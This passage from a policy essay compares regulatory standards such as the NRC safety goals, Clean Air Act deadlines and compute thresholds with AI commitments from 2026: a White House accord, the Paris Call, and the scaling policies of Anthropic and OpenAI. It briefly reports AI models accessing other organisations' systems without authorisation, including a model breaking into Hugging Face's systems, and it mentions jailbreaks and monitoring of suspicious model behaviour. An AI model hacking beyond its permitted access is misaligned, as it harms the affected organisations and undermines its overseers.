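The goals were not legally binding on plant owners. The NRC issued them as a policy statement and said they did not replace its regulations. It couldn't close a plant just for missing them, and a neighbour couldn't sue over them. The risks were also too small to observe directly, so the staff had to estimate them with models of how accidents develop. In practice, the staff often used a simpler figure, a one in 10,000 chance per year of serious damage to the reactor core.

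In 1994 Fischhoff still thought it was too early to judge the result. The NRC went on to use the goals to decide whether to require new safeguards at existing plants and whether to let owners change equipment or procedures. For those changes, guidance from 1998 treats an increase of less than one in a million a year in the chance of core damage as very small.

After the Fukushima accident of 2011, the staff considered requiring plants to move older spent fuel from cooling pools to dry casks sooner. They concluded that the risk from the pools was already far below the safety goals and that the benefit was too small to justify the requirement. The commissioners agreed in 2014. The goals thus limited regulation and saved plant owners money. Someone who wanted the casks might see this as what Edelman predicted, with the public reassured and the industry better off. The numerical goals also cover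 deaths but not contaminated land, which was a large part of the harm at Fukushima.

The NRC had to show its calculation, and critics could argue with it. Its 1986 safety goals carried no penalty, but they still affected what the agency did almost 30 years later because its staff had to use them. The EPA mostly avoided using section 112 of the Clean Air Act for the section's first two decades, even though it had the force of law.

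### The White House Accord

President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia signed, as did Elon Musk for xAI, which appears as SpaceX in later White House statements. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection in the two-page document:

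1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training and in use. Companies should also make sure their models don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that oversees the other three.

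The rule against hacking is the closest to a performance standard, and the signatories had reason to include it. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents. An outsider could in principle count such incidents, but mostly only those that the companies or the victims reveal.

The original text had no dates. The companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force on December 3, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. The last two columns below add to that list.

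| Deadline | Commitment | What an outsider could check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company names one | Its size and its power to stop a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company gives it | What the auditor may see, and when it has to finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The announcement | How good the controls are |
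| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Little, unless the company publishes them | How strict they are |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Whether it met | What it found |

The dates are the most measurable part. By February, a reporter should be able to ask six companies five questions each and get mostly yes or no answers. Those answers would reveal very little about safety, because each company can write its own minimum standards. The commitment on the board committee is even easier to fulfill, since The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that companies "will aim" to have the committee meet.

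The auditors could add real scrutiny, depending on who they are. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a developer, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm might help design a company's controls and then approve them, or agree to leave the biggest risks out of its review. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with very different audits. Desai runs a company that sells accredited assessments and would probably gain from stricter requirements, but the accord does leave these questions open.

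A breach of the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities carries no legal penalty. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no way of enforcing the agreement. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. A company that failed to hire an auditor would get bad publicity and might annoy an administration that showed in June that it could take a model off the market. Neither consequence is predictable, and the administration's reaction depends more on politics than on the agreement. A breach might matter more if the company had written the same control into the safety framework that California requires it to publish.

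Edelman's worry applies to the accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and having the companies police themselves. Duball describes it as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes. Yet public demand for protection continued into December, when members of Congress were still proposing laws that would let the government block dangerous models. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", and the signatories accepted in the text that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Legislators could use the companies' promises as a minimum, since companies that had agreed to an outside audit could hardly call one impossible.

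### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which came out of a November 9 meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France, is broader and even harder to check. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text and lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories, including Britain, Japan, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. The lists differ on Britain, Japan, Sierra Leone and the Japanese company Sakana AI. Late signatures or a reporting error may explain the difference, but it would be a serious problem in a treaty, which must make clear who is bound. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta.

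Several of the commitments could be measurable if someone filled in the details. Developers promised to have mechanisms for shutting down any model under their control, including during training and internal use. An inspector could ask to see one tested, but the signatories didn't specify how quickly the model should shut down. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. In a year, anyone will be able to see whether the repository exists and which companies have contributed. But nobody set a deadline for creating it, and each signatory will presumably decide which of its own findings are sensitive.

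Other promises have conditions that leave a company almost free to choose. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories saw value in quickly sharing information about serious incidents, but promised only to explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help". They also promised strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This promise adds nothing where companies would have to follow demanding standards anyway, or where no standards exist.

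The signatories didn't create a body to check any of this. National authorities and outside evaluators are supposed to provide oversight, but the declaration gives them no new powers. It also has no penalties, so a country or company that broke its word would risk only its reputation. Stanciuc reports that the declaration sets no shared risk limits either, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks enforcement power.

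The agreement may still be useful as a statement of values. Nine governments, by the Dutch count, publicly accepted that developers should be able to shut down their models and that whistleblowers need protection from retaliation. An official in one of those countries who proposes a law on either subject can point to the head of government's signature. Companies can also cite the agreement when a customer or investor asks why they are spending money on shutdown tests.

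### Telling a useful symbol from an empty one

These examples suggest five questions to ask about a newly announced standard or commitment.

1. *Could an outsider tell, by a known date, whether somebody has kept it?* The accord's deadlines meet this test for hiring an auditor but not for the quality of the audit.
2. *Does the person who checks have enough access, and enough independence to report bad news?* An auditor who can lose the contract for an unwelcome finding may have the first without the second.
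3. *What happens if nobody outside is paying attention?* Edelman expected attention to fade, so a useful commitment needs a consequence that doesn't rely on it. The individual limits that replaced overdue EPA standards after 1990 are a good example.
4. *Can people carry it out as written?* If they can't, those responsible will probably look for ways not to apply it, as the EPA did in the 1970s.
5. *Has it changed a decision?* Officials or companies should be able to name something they would otherwise have done differently.

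A commitment doesn't need to pass every test. The nuclear safety goals did badly on the third test, since the NRC could have stopped using them without breaking any law, but they clearly passed the fifth. The 1970 promise of clean air did well on the first test because it had 180-day deadlines, but it failed the fourth so badly that those deadlines rarely applied.

The fifth question is the most informative, but it takes the longest to answer and requires knowing what would have happened without the accord. Anthropic already had outsiders reviewing its risk reports before it signed, so hiring an auditor by December 31 may change little there but could change a lot at a company that had never had one. The clearest sign that the accord had worked would be an auditor reporting that a control failed and the company then delaying a release to fix it.

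## How standards shape the options available later

A safety standard influences products that don't exist yet. It can give a company a reason to develop something that buyers will soon be required to have, or make an idea worthless because nobody could legally sell the result. An upcoming audit of a company's controls similarly affects its next model as well as the current one, because the engineers will build the next one to pass.

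Individual decisions also shape later options, by setting precedents. The NRC's new rule lets applicants rely on an earlier authorisation of the same reactor design, which makes copying that design cheaper than trying a new one, even if the new one would be safer. Similarly, the June 2026 order against Anthropic gives other developers a reason to build their next safeguards around jailbreaks like the one Amazon reported. Nobody held a hearing on whether reactors or safeguards should develop in those directions, whereas when a regulator proposes a standard, people can at least object to its likely effect on later designs.

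### The catalytic converter

Until 1970, American regulators mostly asked carmakers only for what existing technology could do. Under that policy, a company that invents a cleaner device brings a stricter limit on itself, so it has little reason to invent one. A timeline from MIT OpenCourseWare records a government lawsuit that accused the carmakers of colluding to keep clean technologies off the market. The carmakers settled by agreeing, among other things, not to exchange unpublished policy on pollution control devices. In 1970 California and the federal government switched to technology-forcing standards, which set limits that existing technology cannot meet.

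The Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars to emit about 90 percent less of three pollutants within five or six years. Almost no one thought carmakers could do it, according to Palucka's *Doing the Impossible*. In testimony collected in the Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970*, a General Motors vice president told Congress in 1972 that putting catalytic converters on all its 1975 models might conceivably cause a "complete stoppage of the entire production".

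A catalytic converter passes exhaust over a surface coated with metals such as platinum, which turn carbon monoxide and unburned fuel into carbon dioxide and water. Later versions also break down nitrogen oxides. The converter became the industry's main way of meeting the limits, but the full limits took effect late.

| Pollutant | Original limit and first model year | What happened |
|---|---|---|
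| Hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) | 0.41 grams per mile, 1975 | Took effect in 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 grams per mile, 1975 | Took effect in 1981, with waivers for some models |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 grams per mile, 1976 | Congress relaxed the limit to 1.0 from 1981, and the original figure returned only in the 1990s |

The law allowed the head of the EPA, William Ruckelshaus, to give carmakers one extra year. He refused in 1972, but a court told him to reconsider. In 1973 he granted the year and set weaker interim limits for 1975. Congress added more time in 1974, during the energy crisis. Ruckelshaus's successor, Russell Train, allowed another delay in 1975 because of fears that converters gave off sulphuric acid. Congress postponed the limits again in 1977.

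The interim limits did much of the work. They allowed 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons per mile and 15 grams of carbon monoxide. Since the original limits were a tenth of what 1970 cars emitted, the starting points were 4.1 and 34 grams, and the interim limits still required cuts of

1 − 1.5/4.1 = 63 percent for hydrocarbons

1 − 15/34 = 56 percent for carbon monoxide

Carmakers fitted catalytic converters to most of their 1975 models, so the technology arrived in the year Congress had chosen, but the full cut in emissions took another five or six years. An all-or-nothing deadline might have achieved less, because no government would have shut down General Motors to enforce it. The EPA's early standards for hazardous air pollutants were all-or-nothing, and the agency mostly avoided setting them.

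Congress had limited exhaust emissions but let carmakers choose how to meet the limits. Honda developed an engine that burned fuel more cleanly and met the original 1975 limits without a converter. Other companies used converters, which led to a change the limits had not required. Lead ruins the catalyst, so the EPA required unleaded petrol for cars that had one, starting the reduction in leaded petrol that *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* dates to 1974. Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* reports that lead levels in the Los Angeles air were 50 times higher in the 1970s than today. It also says that today's cars are 99 percent cleaner than those of 1970, though this also took several later rounds of tighter limits.

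When Congress set this standard, catalytic converters had existed since the 1950s, and the main obstacles were lead, durability and cost. Inspectors could also measure emissions with instruments. Hagerty quotes a former EPA official who recalls that the government required technology "that nobody knew how to do at the time", but engineers at least knew roughly where to look. A law requiring AI models that no one can jailbreak would be much riskier because there is no comparable prototype.

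### Standards that hold back a better design

A fixed standard can block later designs that don't fit its categories, as the US federal headlight standard did. Regulators wrote it in the 1960s for lamps with two settings, a high beam and a low beam. By the early 2010s, carmakers in Europe were selling adaptive headlights, which keep the high beam on and dim only the part that would dazzle another driver. The US standard had no category for a beam that was neither high nor low, so carmakers couldn't sell these lights in the United States.

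In 2013, Toyota asked the car safety agency to allow adaptive headlights. The agency proposed a change in 2018 and adopted it in 2022, after Congress had ordered it to act. In the meantime, the American Automobile Association found that European adaptive lights lit the road as much as 86 percent better than American low beams. It is hard to say how many crashes the nine-year wait caused, because drivers who see better may also drive faster. But the standard had excluded adaptive lights because the people who wrote it hadn't imagined them, not because they had decided the lights were dangerous.

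A standard can also lock in a particular design while appearing to require only a result. In 1971 the EPA limited new coal-fired power plants to 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat. A plant could comply by installing a scrubber, which washes the gas out of the smoke, or by burning low-sulphur coal. After Congress changed the law in 1977, the EPA required new plants to remove 70 to 90 percent of the sulphur dioxide that their coal would otherwise release, which in practice meant that every new plant needed a scrubber.

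Suppose one plant burns western coal that would release 1.0 pound untreated, and another burns eastern coal that would release 6. The western plant meets the 1971 limit without pollution controls. Under the later rule it still has to buy a scrubber and cut its emissions to 0.3 pounds, while the eastern plant removes 90 percent and emits 0.6. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler argued in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981) that an alliance of environmentalists and eastern coal producers had brought about the scrubber requirement, which they said was very expensive and did little to improve air quality.

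The scrubber rule also affected what inventors worked on. David Popp's study of patents, *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (2003), found that while scrubbers were compulsory, innovation made them cheaper to run but no better at removing sulphur. Scrubbers began to remove more sulphur after Congress let power plants trade emission allowances in 1990, because each extra ton removed was then worth money. An AI law that required developers to block 95 percent of attacks in a named test could similarly lead them to look for the cheapest way to reach 95 percent rather than for ways to block more.

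### Fixing a standard now or waiting to learn

A regulator that fears locking in the wrong design can wait to set a standard until it knows more. To illustrate the value of waiting, suppose a new technology is equally likely to be very dangerous or only slightly dangerous, and nobody can yet tell which.

| | Value to society if danger is high | Value if danger is low | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
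| Strict standard | 100 | 40 | 70 |
| Lax standard | −100 | 100 | 0 |

A regulator that has to choose today, for good, should choose the strict standard. If it waits and finds out the truth, it can pick the strict standard when danger is high and the lax one when danger is low, and get 100 either way. Its average is then 100 minus whatever harm the technology does during the wait. Waiting beats the strict standard if

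100 − harm > 70, so harm < 30

The 30 is the option value of leaving the decision open. The harm in this formula is an average over both possibilities. If the technology does damage during the wait only when danger is high, and there is an even chance of that, the regulator can accept damage of up to 60 in that case, because the average is then at most 30.

The calculation depends on three assumptions, any of which could be wrong: that research will settle the question, that the regulator can never loosen a strict standard, and that it can always impose one later.

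Research may not give a clear answer. If the chance that it will is only 50%, the regulator will have to choose the strict standard without knowing the answer half the time, and the average from waiting falls to 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 70 = 85. Anthropic (2026) described this problem when it announced a new version of its safety policy. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out how much its models could help with dangerous biology. The results remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

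A strict standard may be less permanent than it looks. If the regulator would loosen it half the time after learning that danger was low, the value in the low-danger case rises from 40 to 70, ignoring any losses from strictness before the change. The average is then (100 + 70) / 2 = 85. This gain depends on people still being able to learn about the danger while the strict standard is in force, which a complete ban might prevent.

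Delay can also let a dangerous practice become entrenched. Companies build factories, customers come to depend on the product, and employees may vote against rules that threaten their jobs. Suppose that, if danger is high, there is a 20 percent chance that the regulator learns this too late to impose the strict standard. The value of waiting in the high-danger case then drops to 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−100) = 60, and the average over both cases drops to 80.

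| Assumption | Strict standard now | Waiting, before subtracting harm | Waiting wins if harm is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 70 | 100 | 30 |
| Research has an even chance of being inconclusive | 70 | 85 | 15 |
| Regulator would loosen the standard half the time | 85 | 100 | 15 |
| 20 percent chance that the practice becomes entrenched | 70 | 80 | 10 |
| Both loosening and entrenchment | 85 | 80 | Never |

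In the last row, the strict standard keeps more options open than waiting does, because a developer can relax a safeguard in an afternoon but can't take back a copy that someone has already downloaded. Whether waiting is the flexible choice depends on which mistake is easier to correct.

Carlson and Burtraw, in *Lessons from the Clean Air Act*, want climate policy to outlast the coalition that passed it and still adapt to new information. These aims conflict because a procedure that lets a regulator loosen a mistaken standard also gives an industry a way to get rid of a good one.

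### Computing-power thresholds

The main thing AI laws have fixed early is the amount of computing power that brings a model under the law. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations. California's law sets the threshold at 10²⁶. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces the American figures to a 2023 executive order by President Biden.

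*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) explains why an earlier California bill, SB 1047, set its training compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Supporters wanted to cover the generation of models after GPT-4, and training compute was a rough way to identify it. A regulator could also estimate compute before a model existed, but couldn't do the same for the model's ability to help someone build a weapon. No research had found that models become dangerous at that threshold.

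The measure began to fail almost at once. In September 2024, the month in which California's governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI introduced o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason through a problem before answering. Its results improved when it had more time to reason, but that reasoning happens after training, so it doesn't count towards the threshold. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the threshold. Within months, o3-mini had matched the full-sized o1 in those subjects. Developers had found a better method, which the people who chose the threshold couldn't have known about. OpenAI wasn't avoiding a law, since no such law was in force.

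More efficient training has a similar effect. Suppose developers need only a third as much computing power each year to reach a given level of ability. A model that took 10²⁶ operations at first would take

10²⁶ / 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years

10²⁶ / 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years

After two years, models with the same abilities would fall below California's threshold but not Europe's, and after three years they would fall below both. Meanwhile, computing power gets cheaper, so more companies can afford to train large models that are no longer near the frontier. The threshold becomes both under-inclusive and over-inclusive. SB 1047 included a minimum training cost of $100 million to limit over-inclusion.

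Someone also has to decide which computation counts toward a threshold. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer that uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations on the first stage of training and 1.5 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning would have a total of 9.5 × 10²⁵. If it used another 10²⁵ to generate practice problems for the model, counting those would bring the total to 1.05 × 10²⁶, just over California's threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan list harder cases, such as failed training runs, models that keep learning after release, and a small model that uses a design discovered by a larger, regulated model. A legislature could write a rule for each case, but states might write different rules, and companies near the threshold would have a reason to argue about every one.

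Europe has more ways than California to correct its threshold, and so a better chance of fixing a bad standard, provided the European Commission uses its powers. The Commission can change the number without a new act of parliament, and it can designate a model below the line that it considers risky enough. A developer above the line can try to show that its model doesn't pose systemic risk. The threshold is therefore a presumption that officials can correct case by case. In California, the state's technology department will recommend updates each year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

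Changing the compute threshold wouldn't solve the whole problem if training compute continues to become a less reliable sign of danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the law apply to companies instead, for instance those that spend more than a set amount on AI research in a year. The law would then still cover such a company even if it changed its training method. But it wouldn't cover a small firm that cheaply copied a dangerous model, so a spending threshold still needs something like the Commission's power to designate individual models.

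The 10²⁶ threshold has outlasted the documents that introduced it. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and SB 1047 never became law, yet the threshold appears in California's 2025 law and in the federal blueprint that Americans for Responsible Innovation published in 2026. It does little harm while the duties attached to it are light. If Congress later required a licence at that threshold, developers would have a strong reason to design around it.

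### Anthropic's revised promises

Developers have also tried to bind themselves in advance. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when its models did little more than chat. Under the policy's if-then commitments, the company would put stricter safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help make biological weapons. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by someone who helped develop the idea with METR in 2023, describes one aim as creating "forcing functions", which would make developers work urgently on safeguards because they couldn't proceed without them, a form of technology-forcing that a company applies to itself.

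Anthropic's safety policy partly worked. To meet the policy's ASL-3 requirements, Anthropic developed better classifiers to block dangerous requests, and it activated those safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. Anthropic had written ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and higher levels mostly undefined, expecting to fill them in once it knew more.

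In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the old version had a binary trigger that required the company to stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone. Its detailed safety goals are now "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

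Anthropic gave three main reasons. Its models had come close to some thresholds, and no one could tell whether they had crossed them. Governments had moved more slowly than the company had hoped. And some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible without outside help, since a RAND report had found that protecting a model against the most capable states was not currently possible. Anthropic also argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe by letting the least careful developers set the pace.

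The last argument has some force, but it could have been made just as well in 2023. A promise to stop regardless of what competitors do is useful mainly when competitors don't stop. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay, reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely consider the commitments broken. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* is more sympathetic. It says honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep, but raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

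The new policy still includes some conditional promises. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company says it will delay development as needed if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but the company may drop it once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Clear evidence about competitors would be hard to get in a close race, so the promise may seldom apply.

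### A threshold met by expectation

One threshold in the policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. A model would meet it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold would also be met if the company were to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate. In that case, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

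Doubling means that AI advances as far in one year as it normally would in two. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, one year would bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling the rate of progress is a much higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic reworded the policy in April 2026 because people could read the earlier wording as meaning either one.

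On November 10, 2026, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this with a document from the day before, in which the company said it didn't consider its newest model, Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it wasn't certain. The statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model, while the prospectus concerns where the company's research is heading.

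Acting on expectations fits the option-value argument. A benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind it has finished, so a company that waits for proof may not act until the dangerous period has begun. METR calculated that figures in Anthropic's private August report implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, just below the threshold of 2. In the policy's example, that would mean an annual gain of about 76 instead of 81. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to base a safety decision on that difference.

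But outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can check a measurement. Zinner points out that the filing gives no date or size for the expected speed-up and doesn't identify the models expected to cause it. A company could therefore announce a threshold early, as Anthropic seems to have done, or delay announcing it by forecasting slower progress.

If a model meets the threshold, Anthropic plans to record all its critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for threats, including suspicious behaviour by its own models. It must also get an outside review of any risk report that covers such a model and omits information readers would need to judge the risk. The industry-wide recommendations go further and call for security that would hold even against a company's own chief executive, which Anthropic hasn't promised to achieve alone.

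### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says that if a model under development becomes "Critical" in some dangerous ability, the company must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, even if it never plans to release the model. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out "Critical" hacking ability in a coming model, Astra.

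OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and its largest planned run was still on hold on August 18. Much of the work involving Astra had to wait until it could move to more secure systems. New monitoring was using about 20 percent as much computing power as what it monitored. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model was Critical, the first it had placed at that level.

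The two-week pause is better evidence that a threshold can affect a decision than anything in the text of a policy, because pausing is expensive. But the framework wasn't the only reason for the slowdown. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI cited that incident too, so it might have paused without any framework.

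The framework also gave OpenAI little guidance on what to do next. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had pointed out that the company hadn't specified how it would respond when a model reached a Critical threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023, just as its models approached or reached those thresholds.

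| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Original promise | Stop training past a threshold unless safety is assured | Have adequate safeguards during development at the Critical level |
| What it left open | Most of the safeguards for ASL-4 and above | The particular safeguards for Critical models |
| When it revised the policy | Before reaching the higher levels | As its first model reached the Critical level |
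| Who can overrule or change it | The board, after consulting an independent trust, approves changes that executives propose | Leadership can reject the safety group's advice, with a board committee overseeing the decision |

Both companies wrote detailed requirements for near-term dangers and left the distant ones for later. That was sensible if they wanted to keep their options open, since safeguards designed in 2023 for the models of 2026 would probably have been wrong. But it also made their promises weakest for the most dangerous models, because they had committed to little more than considering what to do once they reached the relevant thresholds.

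The specific parts of a standard are also easy to change. Anthropic's own record lists nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last six months. Some changes tightened the policy, for instance by letting the independent trust demand an outside review, and others loosened it. In May 2025, the month ASL-3 first took effect, the company excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its ASL-3 security had to stop. It called the change minor, and it may have been right that few companies could stop such people. But when a company changes a requirement just as it begins to apply, readers can't tell whether the company is correcting a mistake or backing away from a commitment.

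If any change that weakened a safety commitment took effect only after six months, a company could still fix its mistakes, but it could not lower a requirement in the same month that one of its models had to meet it. Critics would also have time to respond. A government could require this waiting period without deciding what any of the safeguards should be.
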